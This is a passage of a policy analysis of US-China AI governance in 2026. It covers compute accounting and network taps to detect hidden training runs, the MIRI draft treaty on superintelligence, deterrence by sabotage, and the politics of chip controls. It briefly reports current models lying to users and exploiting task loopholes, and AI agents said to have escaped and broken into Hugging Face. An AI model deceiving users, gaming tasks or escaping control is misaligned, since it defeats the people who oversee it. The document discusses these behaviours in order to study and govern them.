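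### A 90-day account for 10,000 chips

To check that a known data centre did nothing else, inspectors can treat computing power like money and see whether the declared spending matches the total. This is called compute accounting. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and inspectors estimate that the company used 40% of this capacity over 90 days. There are 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, so the total is

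10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

The company declares work that required 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and random reruns support its declaration. About 6.1 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the estimated total, remain unexplained. That would keep about 2,000 of the chips busy for the whole period, or all 10,000 for almost 18 days.

The missing operations could be a secret training run, or they may not exist. At full speed the cluster could have done 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so if the company used only 32% of its capacity rather than 40%, the declared work accounts for everything. That difference is quite possible, since Baker and colleagues report that use can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software.

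A third explanation is the method of counting operations. Training software often repeats calculations because this can be quicker than storing and retrieving the results. If the company declared only the original operations and its chips repeated a quarter of them, the chips did about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations without any secret run.

Inspectors could begin by rerunning part of the declared job on the same type of chip, with the company's own code. If the rerun used 32% of the chip's capacity, the declared work would account for all 90 days. If it used 40%, the declared work should have taken about 72 days, and the company would have to explain the other 18. Inspectors could also count how many calculations the software repeated.

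Next, inspectors could check when the chips were busy. Power readings for each server might show that the whole cluster stood idle for two weeks during repairs. If the chips were instead working hard in those weeks, records from network taps could show whether the traffic matched the declared job. Inspectors could also ask the staff who were on duty.

Inspectors need more precise measurements to rule out smaller secret runs. In this cluster, each percentage point of use equals about 7.8 × 10²³ operations over the 90 days, so an error of two points could hide a run of about 1.6 × 10²⁴. If the same fifth went unexplained every 90 days, the gaps would add up to more than 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, almost as much as the company declared for one 90-day period.

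Power readings alone cannot provide that precision, because the energy an operation needs varies with the type of calculation and the state of the chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this effect on Nvidia's A100 chip. With only a power record, they could not rule out hidden work somewhat larger than the chip's entire declared capacity. When they assumed that inspectors could also repeat the declared work under matching conditions and rely on other restrictions, the hidden work they could not rule out fell to about 6% of capacity.

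If the same 6% applied to the 10,000 chips, inspectors could rule out a secret run of more than about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations. They could exclude a run that filled the whole gap, but not one about two-thirds that size. The measurements come from tests on single chips and assume a perfect meter and a declaration that inspectors have already confirmed, so results could be worse in a real data centre.

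Kimpson and colleagues' result also shows that a method listed as "ready" can still reveal little. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes power monitoring and physical inspection as deployable now, while on-chip counters of operations and proofs of training still need research. Power meters are easy to install, but inspectors with only power meters would learn very little about hidden work.

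### What the prototypes measured

One simpler idea is to limit the connections between servers. During large-scale training, servers must constantly exchange updates to the model. When they answer users' questions, each group of servers can work almost alone, exchanging only questions and answers. A strict limit on traffic should therefore make large-scale training impractical while still letting a company serve its customers.

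*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) measured traffic between two connected servers with two A100 chips each. Training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the servers, roughly 100,000 times the average of about 10 kilobytes a second for answering questions. A rough calculation for a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, gave a similar ratio.

The researchers proposed a limit of 1 megabyte a second. Text and video generation stayed well below it, but image generation reached about 700 kilobytes a second, so a busier, legitimate image service could exceed the limit. Loading a model onto the chips also briefly exceeded it. The researchers then tried a training method designed to need less communication, which reduced the traffic about a hundredfold, but they concluded that the mechanism withstood this basic attempt to get around it.

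The result is encouraging for such a cheap test, but four chips is far fewer than 10,000. The monitoring software also ran on computers that the inspected company would control, so a real system would need a way to prove that nobody had altered the readings. The main long-term threat is better methods of spreading training over distant computers, which companies have ordinary commercial reasons to develop.

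Other groups are working on taps; Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention physical prototypes by Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* compares ways of hashing traffic on different equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway for all data entering or leaving a cluster. The gateway copies the signals with simple optical splitters, so the two sides don't have to agree on a processor that both trust. It generates any random numbers it needs through a procedure like a joint coin toss. The design does not address hidden data centres.

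*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper, describes a system that combines several of these pieces and that engineers could add quickly to existing data centres. Taps record evidence of each calculation the model makes, and several different trusted computers repeat some of the work. According to the paper, isolating the cluster from outside networks, monitoring it physically and wiping its memory would add further protection, which suggests that a tap alone could fail in many ways.

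### How soon inspectors could use them

Published estimates of the time needed range from months to several years, partly because they cover different tasks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a demonstration of the gateway would take a small team of engineers a few months. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that checking compliance with AI rules in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one tamper-resistant device in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. They expected most other methods to require years of research first.

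Two years after that estimate, the publicly described devices still seem to be designs and small prototypes. This doesn't show the estimate was wrong, because nobody made the large effort it probably required. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on such devices, and funding announced in 2025, expected to total $2 million to $10 million, for a wider group of hardware mechanisms. The higher figure would buy about 330 chips at $30,000 each.

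Manufacturing the devices would take more time. The most precise checks might need one for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. Inspectors could instead use one for each rack of servers and accept larger errors.

David Sacks's complaint that "we can't verify" was therefore mostly fair in late 2026, if he meant using technical devices to check a Chinese pause. It is a weaker reason to avoid working on the devices, since that work would make such checks possible.

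### What rivals could start now

American and Chinese researchers could publish work on the same open problems without building anything together. They might study how to tell from traffic records whether a cluster ran only the declared job, or how efficiently a given cluster should be able to run that job. Each side would reveal little beyond general engineering skill. However, the research on efficiency could also help companies train models faster.

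Openness can also make inspectors' work harder, since a cheat can exploit a published weakness before anyone fixes it. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details for outside experts to examine and keeping others confidential. Rivals could do the same by sharing a tap's design and the faults already fixed in it, while each side kept some of its analysis methods secret.

The next possibility is joint red-teaming, in which experts try to break a device before anyone relies on it. They could test a tap that had never been used with a real AI model, so no model or customer data would be at risk. The experts might still reveal how they attack hardware, which intelligence agencies would like to know. Such experts are also scarce. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students.

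The greater danger is a planted flaw, which Bucknall and colleagues also worried about. It could later let a partner falsify the readings or steal data. Baker and colleagues recommend a simple, open design that is identical in both countries. Each side would monitor how the devices are made, scan them and take random samples apart. The inspected side could also keep the devices off the internet and limit what information leaves the building.

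These precautions work better against added parts than against a subtle mistake in the agreed design. A team may find such a mistake during the tests and tell only its own government. Using the same design in both countries does not solve this, because a secret flaw helps only the side that knows about it. Rewards for outside researchers could make someone else more likely to report the flaw, but they would have to be large. Baker and colleagues note that hardware companies rarely offer more than $100,000 even for critical discoveries, and an intelligence agency might consider that cheap. Governments would do better to assume that any one device may fail, and to keep evidence that does not depend on it.

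Rivals could also try the equipment on one small cluster that holds no secrets. The host would train an openly available model on public data, and the visitors would use taps and power meters to check the host's declarations. The blogger nacicankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that workshop participants were interested in building small demonstrations from off-the-shelf parts.

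The trial would be most useful if the host sometimes broke the rules on purpose. Before the trial, the host could list the runs that would contain undeclared work in a sealed document. The visitors would judge whether each run broke the rules, and then both sides would open the document and count the missed violations and false alarms.

Measuring the rate of false alarms would take many runs. If the visitors raised no false alarm in 20 honest runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it was below 1% would take about 300 honest runs without a false alarm. This seems feasible because runs on a small cluster can be short, but the results might not hold for thousands of chips and the much more varied work of a real company.

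The host would reveal how it operates the cluster, and the visitors would reveal how good their instruments are. A planted flaw could do little harm during the trial but much more if the host later used the same computers for valuable models. The host should therefore keep the cluster permanently separate from its other systems or destroy the equipment after the trial.

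## A full treaty on paper: the 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty in 15 articles. The treaty would stop every country from developing more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. The paper's four authors work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

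The draft treaty is far from a low-risk step, and its authors accept that governments don't currently want it. But a full treaty has to settle questions that a dialogue or an alert line can leave open, so the draft is useful even to people who would never sign it.

The idea of a global limit predates the MIRI draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons, as the MIRI draft does. MIRI's companion version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, says that its authors are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and that they expect governments to spread the provisions over several treaties.

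### The premise and who rejects it

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Scher and colleagues think developers will probably build it before they solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training rather than from rules developers write, and nobody can read in those numbers why the model made a particular choice. Current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, although developers try to prevent this. Scher and colleagues argue that if developers can't solve these problems, they are unlikely to solve harder ones in a system so powerful that nobody could recover from a mistake. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

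Many experts think the danger is smaller. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. The rest apparently put the chance lower. Some developers hope early advanced systems will do much of the alignment research, which could make a long halt unnecessary. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would already be dangerous.

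Others disagree more completely and oppose any requirements on AI developers, a position that *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls "hands-off". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject that position and think people would probably lose control if AI systems took over AI research at full speed. They also reject a halt, because they don't believe rivals would keep to it.

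Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify their agreement. Whether it would depends on how much of the risk the agreement would remove. Governments could accept very large sacrifices to cut the chance from 10% to 2%, but the case would be much weaker if secret projects continued and the chance fell only to 9%. A government could therefore share the authors' fear and still reject the draft because it doubted that the rules would work.

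### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its authors would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. "Existing" models in the table are those trained before the agreement takes effect.

| Training run | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | Up to 10²² | No report or approval |
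| Existing model | 10²² to 10²³ | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Existing model | Above 10²³ | Banned |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| New model | Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the maximum, and MIRI notes that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025. People could keep using existing models, but new general-purpose models would have to be trained with less computation than many of them.

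Governments would also have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Few individuals own that many, so the rule would mostly affect companies, universities and governments. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them in monitored buildings, and owners of small clusters might have to use theirs remotely.

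Finding the clusters would be much harder than defining them. Article V gives governments 120 days to register all of them, but an appendix to the paper allows two years for the smallest. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. By their figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in less than three hours.

The limits on research would be more unusual. The draft restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread over many small sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. The inspecting body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to ban. The rules on banned work also cover funding, teaching and publishing it. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

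To check this, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, which seems a manageable number. They suggest monitoring the main chip companies rather than their staff, because those companies employ about a million people.

### Who decides, and what other countries receive

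The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council that runs the agreement, and the Council would act only when both agreed. It would oversee a new Coalition Technical Body, which would register chips, coordinate inspections and test the models that the rules still allow. Either country could veto the Body's decisions. Each would also run its own checks and receive everything the Body learns, so neither would have to trust an international staff.

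This arrangement reflects who leads in AI, but it makes the limits hard to tighten. In an emergency, the Body's Director-General could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both Council members approved it. Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it protects the limits from pressure to relax them. But better training methods make a fixed limit weaker every year, so a government that wanted looser rules could get them by vetoing every reduction.

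Other countries would have much less say. They could propose amendments and send representatives to the division that defines restricted research, but the Council could change the treaty without their consent. In return, they could buy AI chips under supervision, use existing models, and pay nothing towards the regular budget. Every transfer of chipmaking equipment, however, would need the Council's approval. A country such as India or Brazil could therefore use AI but would need permission from both the United States and China to import the tools for its own chip industry.

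Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join under pressure from the two superpowers, or once they understand the danger. Members would normally not sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. This might persuade a small country that needs chips to join, but a larger one could reasonably ask for a vote on the Council. The draft allows more Council members, though each would also have a veto.

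Taiwan is a special problem because the company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there, and China does not recognise Taiwan as a state. The paper suggests copying a nuclear arrangement under which Taiwan accepts international inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Thirty hours of unexplained traffic

A hypothetical case shows how the draft would handle ambiguous evidence. Suppose a monitored data centre in Texas has 2,000 H100s and has declared that they only answer users' questions with an existing model. Network monitors then record 30 hours of heavy traffic between its servers, of the kind that training produces. At the authors' assumed speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip, the most that the chips could have done is

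2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 108,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10²³ operations.

If the operator was training the existing model further, it broke the ban on runs above 10²³. If it was training a new model, it stayed below 10²⁴ but did not get approval. If it was only copying model files to replacement servers, it did nothing wrong. The difference matters because the draft treats unauthorised development that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

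China would notify the United States, the Director-General and the Council of its concern. The American government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. Suppose it replies that the operator was replacing servers and confirms this with logs for 22 of the 30 hours, but a fault destroyed the logs for the other eight. In those eight hours the chips could have done at most about 5.8 × 10²² operations, which is below both bans but above the 10²² threshold for requiring approval. So at worst, the operator did a run of a permitted size without getting approval.

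China could now request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. If the United States agreed, it would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Both governments would have to approve the inspectors. The inspectors might find the old servers, the purchase records and an unchanged copy of the model. The Council could then close the case and require the operator to keep backup logs.

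But the United States could also refuse, because the Council needs its consent to order the inspection. The Council could not formally find a violation without American consent either. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the draft, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

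China would then have to decide alone what to do. Article XII allows a member to take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities, if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The member should normally try sanctions and other measures first, but it doesn't need the Council's permission to act. Eight hours of missing logs are weak evidence, but China would judge for itself whether they were credible enough. The Council would review the action afterwards, but China could block any finding against itself.

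The draft already includes a less dangerous option, which requires owners to switch off their chips if the Technical Body cannot be sure what the chips are doing. In Texas, the operator would lose some revenue, but nobody would have to prove its guilt. However, the United States could again use its veto to overrule the Body. Governments could exempt this one measure from vetoes and limit how often each side may request it, just as the draft caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country. Without such a change, the procedure works well only when the accused government wants to clear its name.

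### What it costs to cheat or leave

After confirming a violation, the Council could require more monitoring, demand that a country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. These penalties are credible against a smaller country but mostly theoretical against the United States or China, because each would have to agree to its own punishment. The real deterrent for either superpower would be the other's freedom to retaliate.

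A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable all its registered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. Either superpower seems unlikely to dismantle its AI industry in order to leave, and a government that expected to be held to this might never join. The paper also mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let each superpower permanently disable the other's chips. These would make leaving harder but also give a rival, or anyone who hacked the switches, great power over a country's economy.

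### Certifying countries instead

The MIRI draft would place foreign inspectors inside data centres. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a less intrusive design. Each government would regulate its own developers, and a new International AI Organization would certify countries whose rules and oversight met international standards, rather than certifying individual companies or projects.

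*International Governance of Civilian AI* proposes enforcing the certificates through trade. Countries could ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries specialised hardware. A country might have to adopt both measures to receive its own certificate, which would stop members from quietly trading with countries that ignore the standards. The proposal is modelled partly on the international bodies for civil aviation and shipping.

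Certification gives smaller countries a clear reason to join and doesn't require agreement that superintelligence would be fatal. It also exposes fewer secrets, since the organisation would mainly examine a country's system of oversight. But customs officers would struggle to tell whether a foreign company had used AI to design a car or write its software. Trade penalties would also be expensive to impose on the United States or China, and a secret government project might export nothing. The design therefore seems better suited to ordinary safety standards than to stopping a superpower.

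### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on the threat of sabotage instead of a treaty. They argue that a state racing towards superintelligence could either lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it finishes, and a state that expects this has less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

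The argument depends on sabotage being fairly easy. Hendrycks and colleagues list insiders who corrupt training data, hackers who damage cooling systems and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. A state could build underground, but construction could take three to five times as long and rivals could interfere in the meantime. To keep the threats from leading to war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate and that developers build large data centres away from cities.

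Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because nobody could check whether a rival had stopped. These objections are weaker against the MIRI draft, which includes inspections and the threat of attack. The two proposals are similar in that both back inspections with threats. Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and under the MIRI draft, China could make a similar threat if the United States refused an inspection in Texas.

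The draft differs from deterrence mainly in setting a numerical limit in advance. Under deterrence, each state decides for itself when a rival's project has become intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, but without an agreed limit, two governments could easily disagree about which projects are dangerous.

Mistakes are also likely. Because training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, covert sabotage is hard to detect, and a government might blame a rival for an accident. It might also blame a rival for the actions of an escaped AI agent like those that broke into Hugging Face.

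| | MIRI draft | Country certification | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states try to control | Training, chips and research | Each country's oversight of civilian AI | A rival's bid for AI dominance |
| Who judges | Technical Body, the United States and China | International AI Organization | Each state for itself |
| Who must take part | The United States and China first, then nearly everyone | Enough trading countries to make exclusion costly | No formal members |
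| Main penalty | Sanctions, loss of hardware, attack | Loss of trade and hardware | Sabotage, possibly attack |
| Main benefit for smaller states | Supervised access to chips and existing AI | Access to markets and hardware | None in particular |

### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, training that now takes 10²⁴ operations would need only 10²² a little over four years from now. Sixteen chips could then do it in a week, and the developer would not have to report it.

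The draft therefore restricts research as well. The Technical Body would also test permitted models for unexpected progress and lower the limits if necessary. But the restrictions would have to be very effective. If they slowed annual progress from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the same hundredfold improvement would still arrive after about 11 years, well short of the decades the authors think the halt may need to last.

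Small research groups would also be hard to find. Scher and colleagues admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless AI from dangerous AI during inspections.

Limits on training also do little about the models that already exist. In August 2025 the authors thought these models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgement is now more than a year old. If existing models could do much of the research on better AI, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use them, which would be far more intrusive.

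### Power and lost benefits

An agreement that registers chips and tracks researchers could help an authoritarian government control its citizens. It would also give two governments unusual influence over everyone else's technology. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers but argue that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control it.

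That comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. If it is distant or impossible, the new powers would protect people from very little. The authors suggest keeping the powers narrow and making their use transparent, though some information would have to stay secret.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* responds to a similar worry about power with a different proposal, a single international project with a monopoly on developing AGI (AI that performs at a human level across all cognitive tasks). The project would be designed partly to keep the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. It might preserve more of AI's benefits, but it would also continue the development that the MIRI authors consider too dangerous.

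They acknowledge that a halt would give up useful capabilities, harm the AI industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. But they argue that people could keep using current models and that specialised AI for medicine or industry could still improve. This would preserve only some of the benefits. A more capable general model might discover treatments that no specialised one would, and nobody knows how many patients would go without them during a 20-year halt.

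### Countries that stay outside

A halt by one or two countries would not last long. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would give the nearest Chinese company about six months to catch up. A joint pause by the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else reached the same level. They propose keeping chips from countries outside the agreement, then imposing sanctions and, if those fail, using sabotage or force.

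This is more plausible than it sounds because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a country outside the agreement would struggle to build its own supply. But the draft would also allow attacks on countries that never signed it, citing the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. A country under attack would hardly accept that a treaty between other states made the attack lawful. If that country had nuclear weapons, an attack on its data centres could cause the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent.

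### Parts that governments could adopt first

Scher and colleagues describe one possible path to the full agreement, starting with joint statements and limited exchanges of information. They present it as a scenario, not a recommendation. MIRI also distinguishes intermediate steps that governments could adopt more easily from measures that would address the main danger.

The United States and China have already begun work on one of these preliminary steps. The paper's immediate measures include hotlines between officials, which are much like the two governments' planned channel for AI incidents. The governments could add the draft agreement's timetable for questions, which allows 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. The timetable would work without any limit on AI, and each government could decide how much to reveal in its answer.

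The two sides could also exchange the locations of their largest data centres. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably already find sites with around 10,000 H100s, so a list of these would reveal little. It would still give both sides practice in declaring chips and checking each other's declarations. Later stages would reveal more, as they include advance notice of large training runs and yearly confidential reports on what important AI systems can do.

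Each country could take some measures alone, such as tracking chips within its borders and passing a law that protects employees who report dangerous AI work, even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement. The paper also suggests a joint promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or banks. Like the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, this promise would be easy to publish and almost impossible to verify.

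The limit of 10²⁴ operations is much harder to adopt separately. Without a register of chips, nobody could check compliance, and without limits on research, the limit would weaken every year. The right to attack AI facilities is the part governments should be most careful not to adopt early, because without inspections they would have to guess what was inside.

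## Political conditions for agreement

An alert line or a list of data centres is fairly easy to design, so whether the United States and China adopt such steps depends mostly on politics. Agreement is more likely if both governments fear the same danger, if neither expects cooperation to put it at a disadvantage, and if disputes over chips and trade don't disrupt their work on AI safety. It also needs domestic support, backing from the companies that build the models and, to some extent, backing from other countries. None of these conditions was fully in place by early December 2026.

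### A danger both governments recognise

Official statements changed a good deal during 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that a second round of the Geneva talks was never on the agenda after Trump returned to office in 2025. Around the time of the May 2026 summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a step change in the power of one large language model", probably Claude Mythos, and the US and Chinese governments agreed to talk.

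Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 15 September, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control" (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had just called for a "security barrier" around AI and closer supervision of data, algorithms and computing power (Infobae, *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación*, 2026). China's leadership probably sees AI as a security problem as well as an industry, since the head of an intelligence ministry is writing about it.

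Trump's own statements are the main evidence against a shared fear. In September he said that the robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reported that he was milder in Shenzhen in November, where he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, without specifying which. However, his officials had proposed the incident channel less than a week after the "hoax" remark, which suggests they thought AI systems could get out of hand.

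The two governments seem to agree more about misuse than about loss of control. The Fudan analysis notes that Bessent presented the planned protocol as protection against criminals and terrorists, not as a constraint on states. Both governments can accept this because neither has to admit that its own laboratories are part of the problem. Loss of control is more awkward to discuss because an escaped agent always comes from a laboratory.

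### Whether cooperation would cost the lead

Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". Trump has drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from that lead. On 29 September, days after agreeing to the incident channel, he said he hadn't wanted to do anything with China because the United States was ahead. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He also promised never to stifle AI's growth and said the race would probably have no second place.

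Trump doesn't reject every safety measure. After the May summit he said that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", and he spoke of "guardrails" again in September and November. He has never explained what he means by the word, so one can infer at most that he will accept measures that don't slow American companies down. A limit on training would slow them down, but an alert line or a shared definition of an incident would not.

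It is also unclear how large the American lead is. Bessent called China "substantially behind", but the Fudan analysis cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers. American private investment in AI, however, was about 23 times China's. Either belief can hinder a slowdown, because an American official who thinks the lead is large sees no need to bargain, and one who thinks it is small worries about losing it.

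China has a different reason for caution. If it is six months behind and both countries halve their pace of progress, it would need 12 months to reach the United States' current level. The gap in ability would stay the same, but it would last twice as long. This should reassure Americans who fear that a joint slowdown would cost them the lead, but it also makes a slowdown unattractive to China.

On 14 September, Guo responded to calls for a slowdown from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Many reports took this to mean that he rejected a slowdown, and he certainly rejected Amodei's version, which included limits on China's access to chips. Guo did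 not say what China would do if the United States offered to slow down on equal terms, and he had no need to because Trump opposed a slowdown.

### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule against two ways in which Chinese companies get around American export controls. One is to rent the best chips, which they cannot import, by using them over the internet in a data centre in another country. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips (12 million units of "total processing performance") (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

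Chips can also reach China through smuggling. The rule requires licences for all shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the American government sees a high risk that dealers will divert them to China. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that officials will review applications to supply data centres in these countries case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban.

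China's foreign ministry called the US rule restricting remote access to advanced semiconductors "typical economic coercion". The Commerce Ministry was more careful, threatening countermeasures if the United States persisted but also asking for consultations, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the same day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised closer cooperation on AI. It is unclear whether China has taken countermeasures.

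The dispute did not stop the leaders from meeting, which is evidence that the two governments can keep safety talks separate from the issue of chips. But a summit is probably easier to protect from such disputes than a working meeting between technical staff. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the AI session planned for 27 November took place.

China may also have had its own reason to keep the meeting. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that Beijing blamed the new limits on divisions within the American administration and wanted to stay close to the president to prevent further limits. If she is right, China came partly because of the chips and had not accepted separating them from other subjects. Its interest in talking could fade if the talks never bring relief from the limits.

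The people involved are also hard to separate. According to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule and directed its release. Chinese officials in the AI dialogue must therefore discuss testing practices with Treasury Secretary Bessent, whose department helped write the rule. This makes any promise to keep the AI dialogue and chip controls separate harder to believe, although it arguably helps that he knows how decisions on one will affect the other.

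According to the Fudan analysis, chips are the most practical and most easily verified test of each side's sincerity about the AI dialogue. Yet offering China more chips would not necessarily win its trust. In May the United States reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 for each, but Nvidia had not delivered any when the analysis appeared later that month. The American government wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. American-made devices for checking compliance with an AI agreement would probably meet the same suspicion.

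Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society raised China's question in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The question is fairly easy to answer for an alert line, because a warning is useful whatever chips a country can buy, but it has no obvious answer for a joint limit on training.

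### Two leaders and their opponents at home

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would "never have a problem" while the two of them were in charge, The Straits Times reported. The arrangement's reliance on two people is also its weakness, since Trump has only about two years left in office. *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) describes the whole process as bilateral, transactional and centred on the leaders.

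Liu also finds that the two governments mean different things by the "strategic stability" they agreed to in May. The Americans mainly want calmer trade. Beijing takes the phrase to include respect for China's "core interests", above all Taiwan. Chinese officials could therefore see a dispute over Taiwan as a breach of the understanding that the AI talks depend on, even if nothing had gone wrong in the talks themselves.

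Leaders who get on well can still start arrangements that outlast them. Liu thinks the new US-China Board of Trade matters more than any single purchase because it gives the two sides a regular place to bargain. The AI dialogue could develop in the same way if officials met on fixed dates instead of waiting for the next summit.

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that they intend to press the administration for stricter chip controls. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have already asked for records of a chip-smuggling investigation. The new Congress takes office in January, when the trade truce expires. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the most prominent business opponent of the controls, resigned in November amid an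 alleged espionage scandal, which has encouraged members of Congress who want a harder line.

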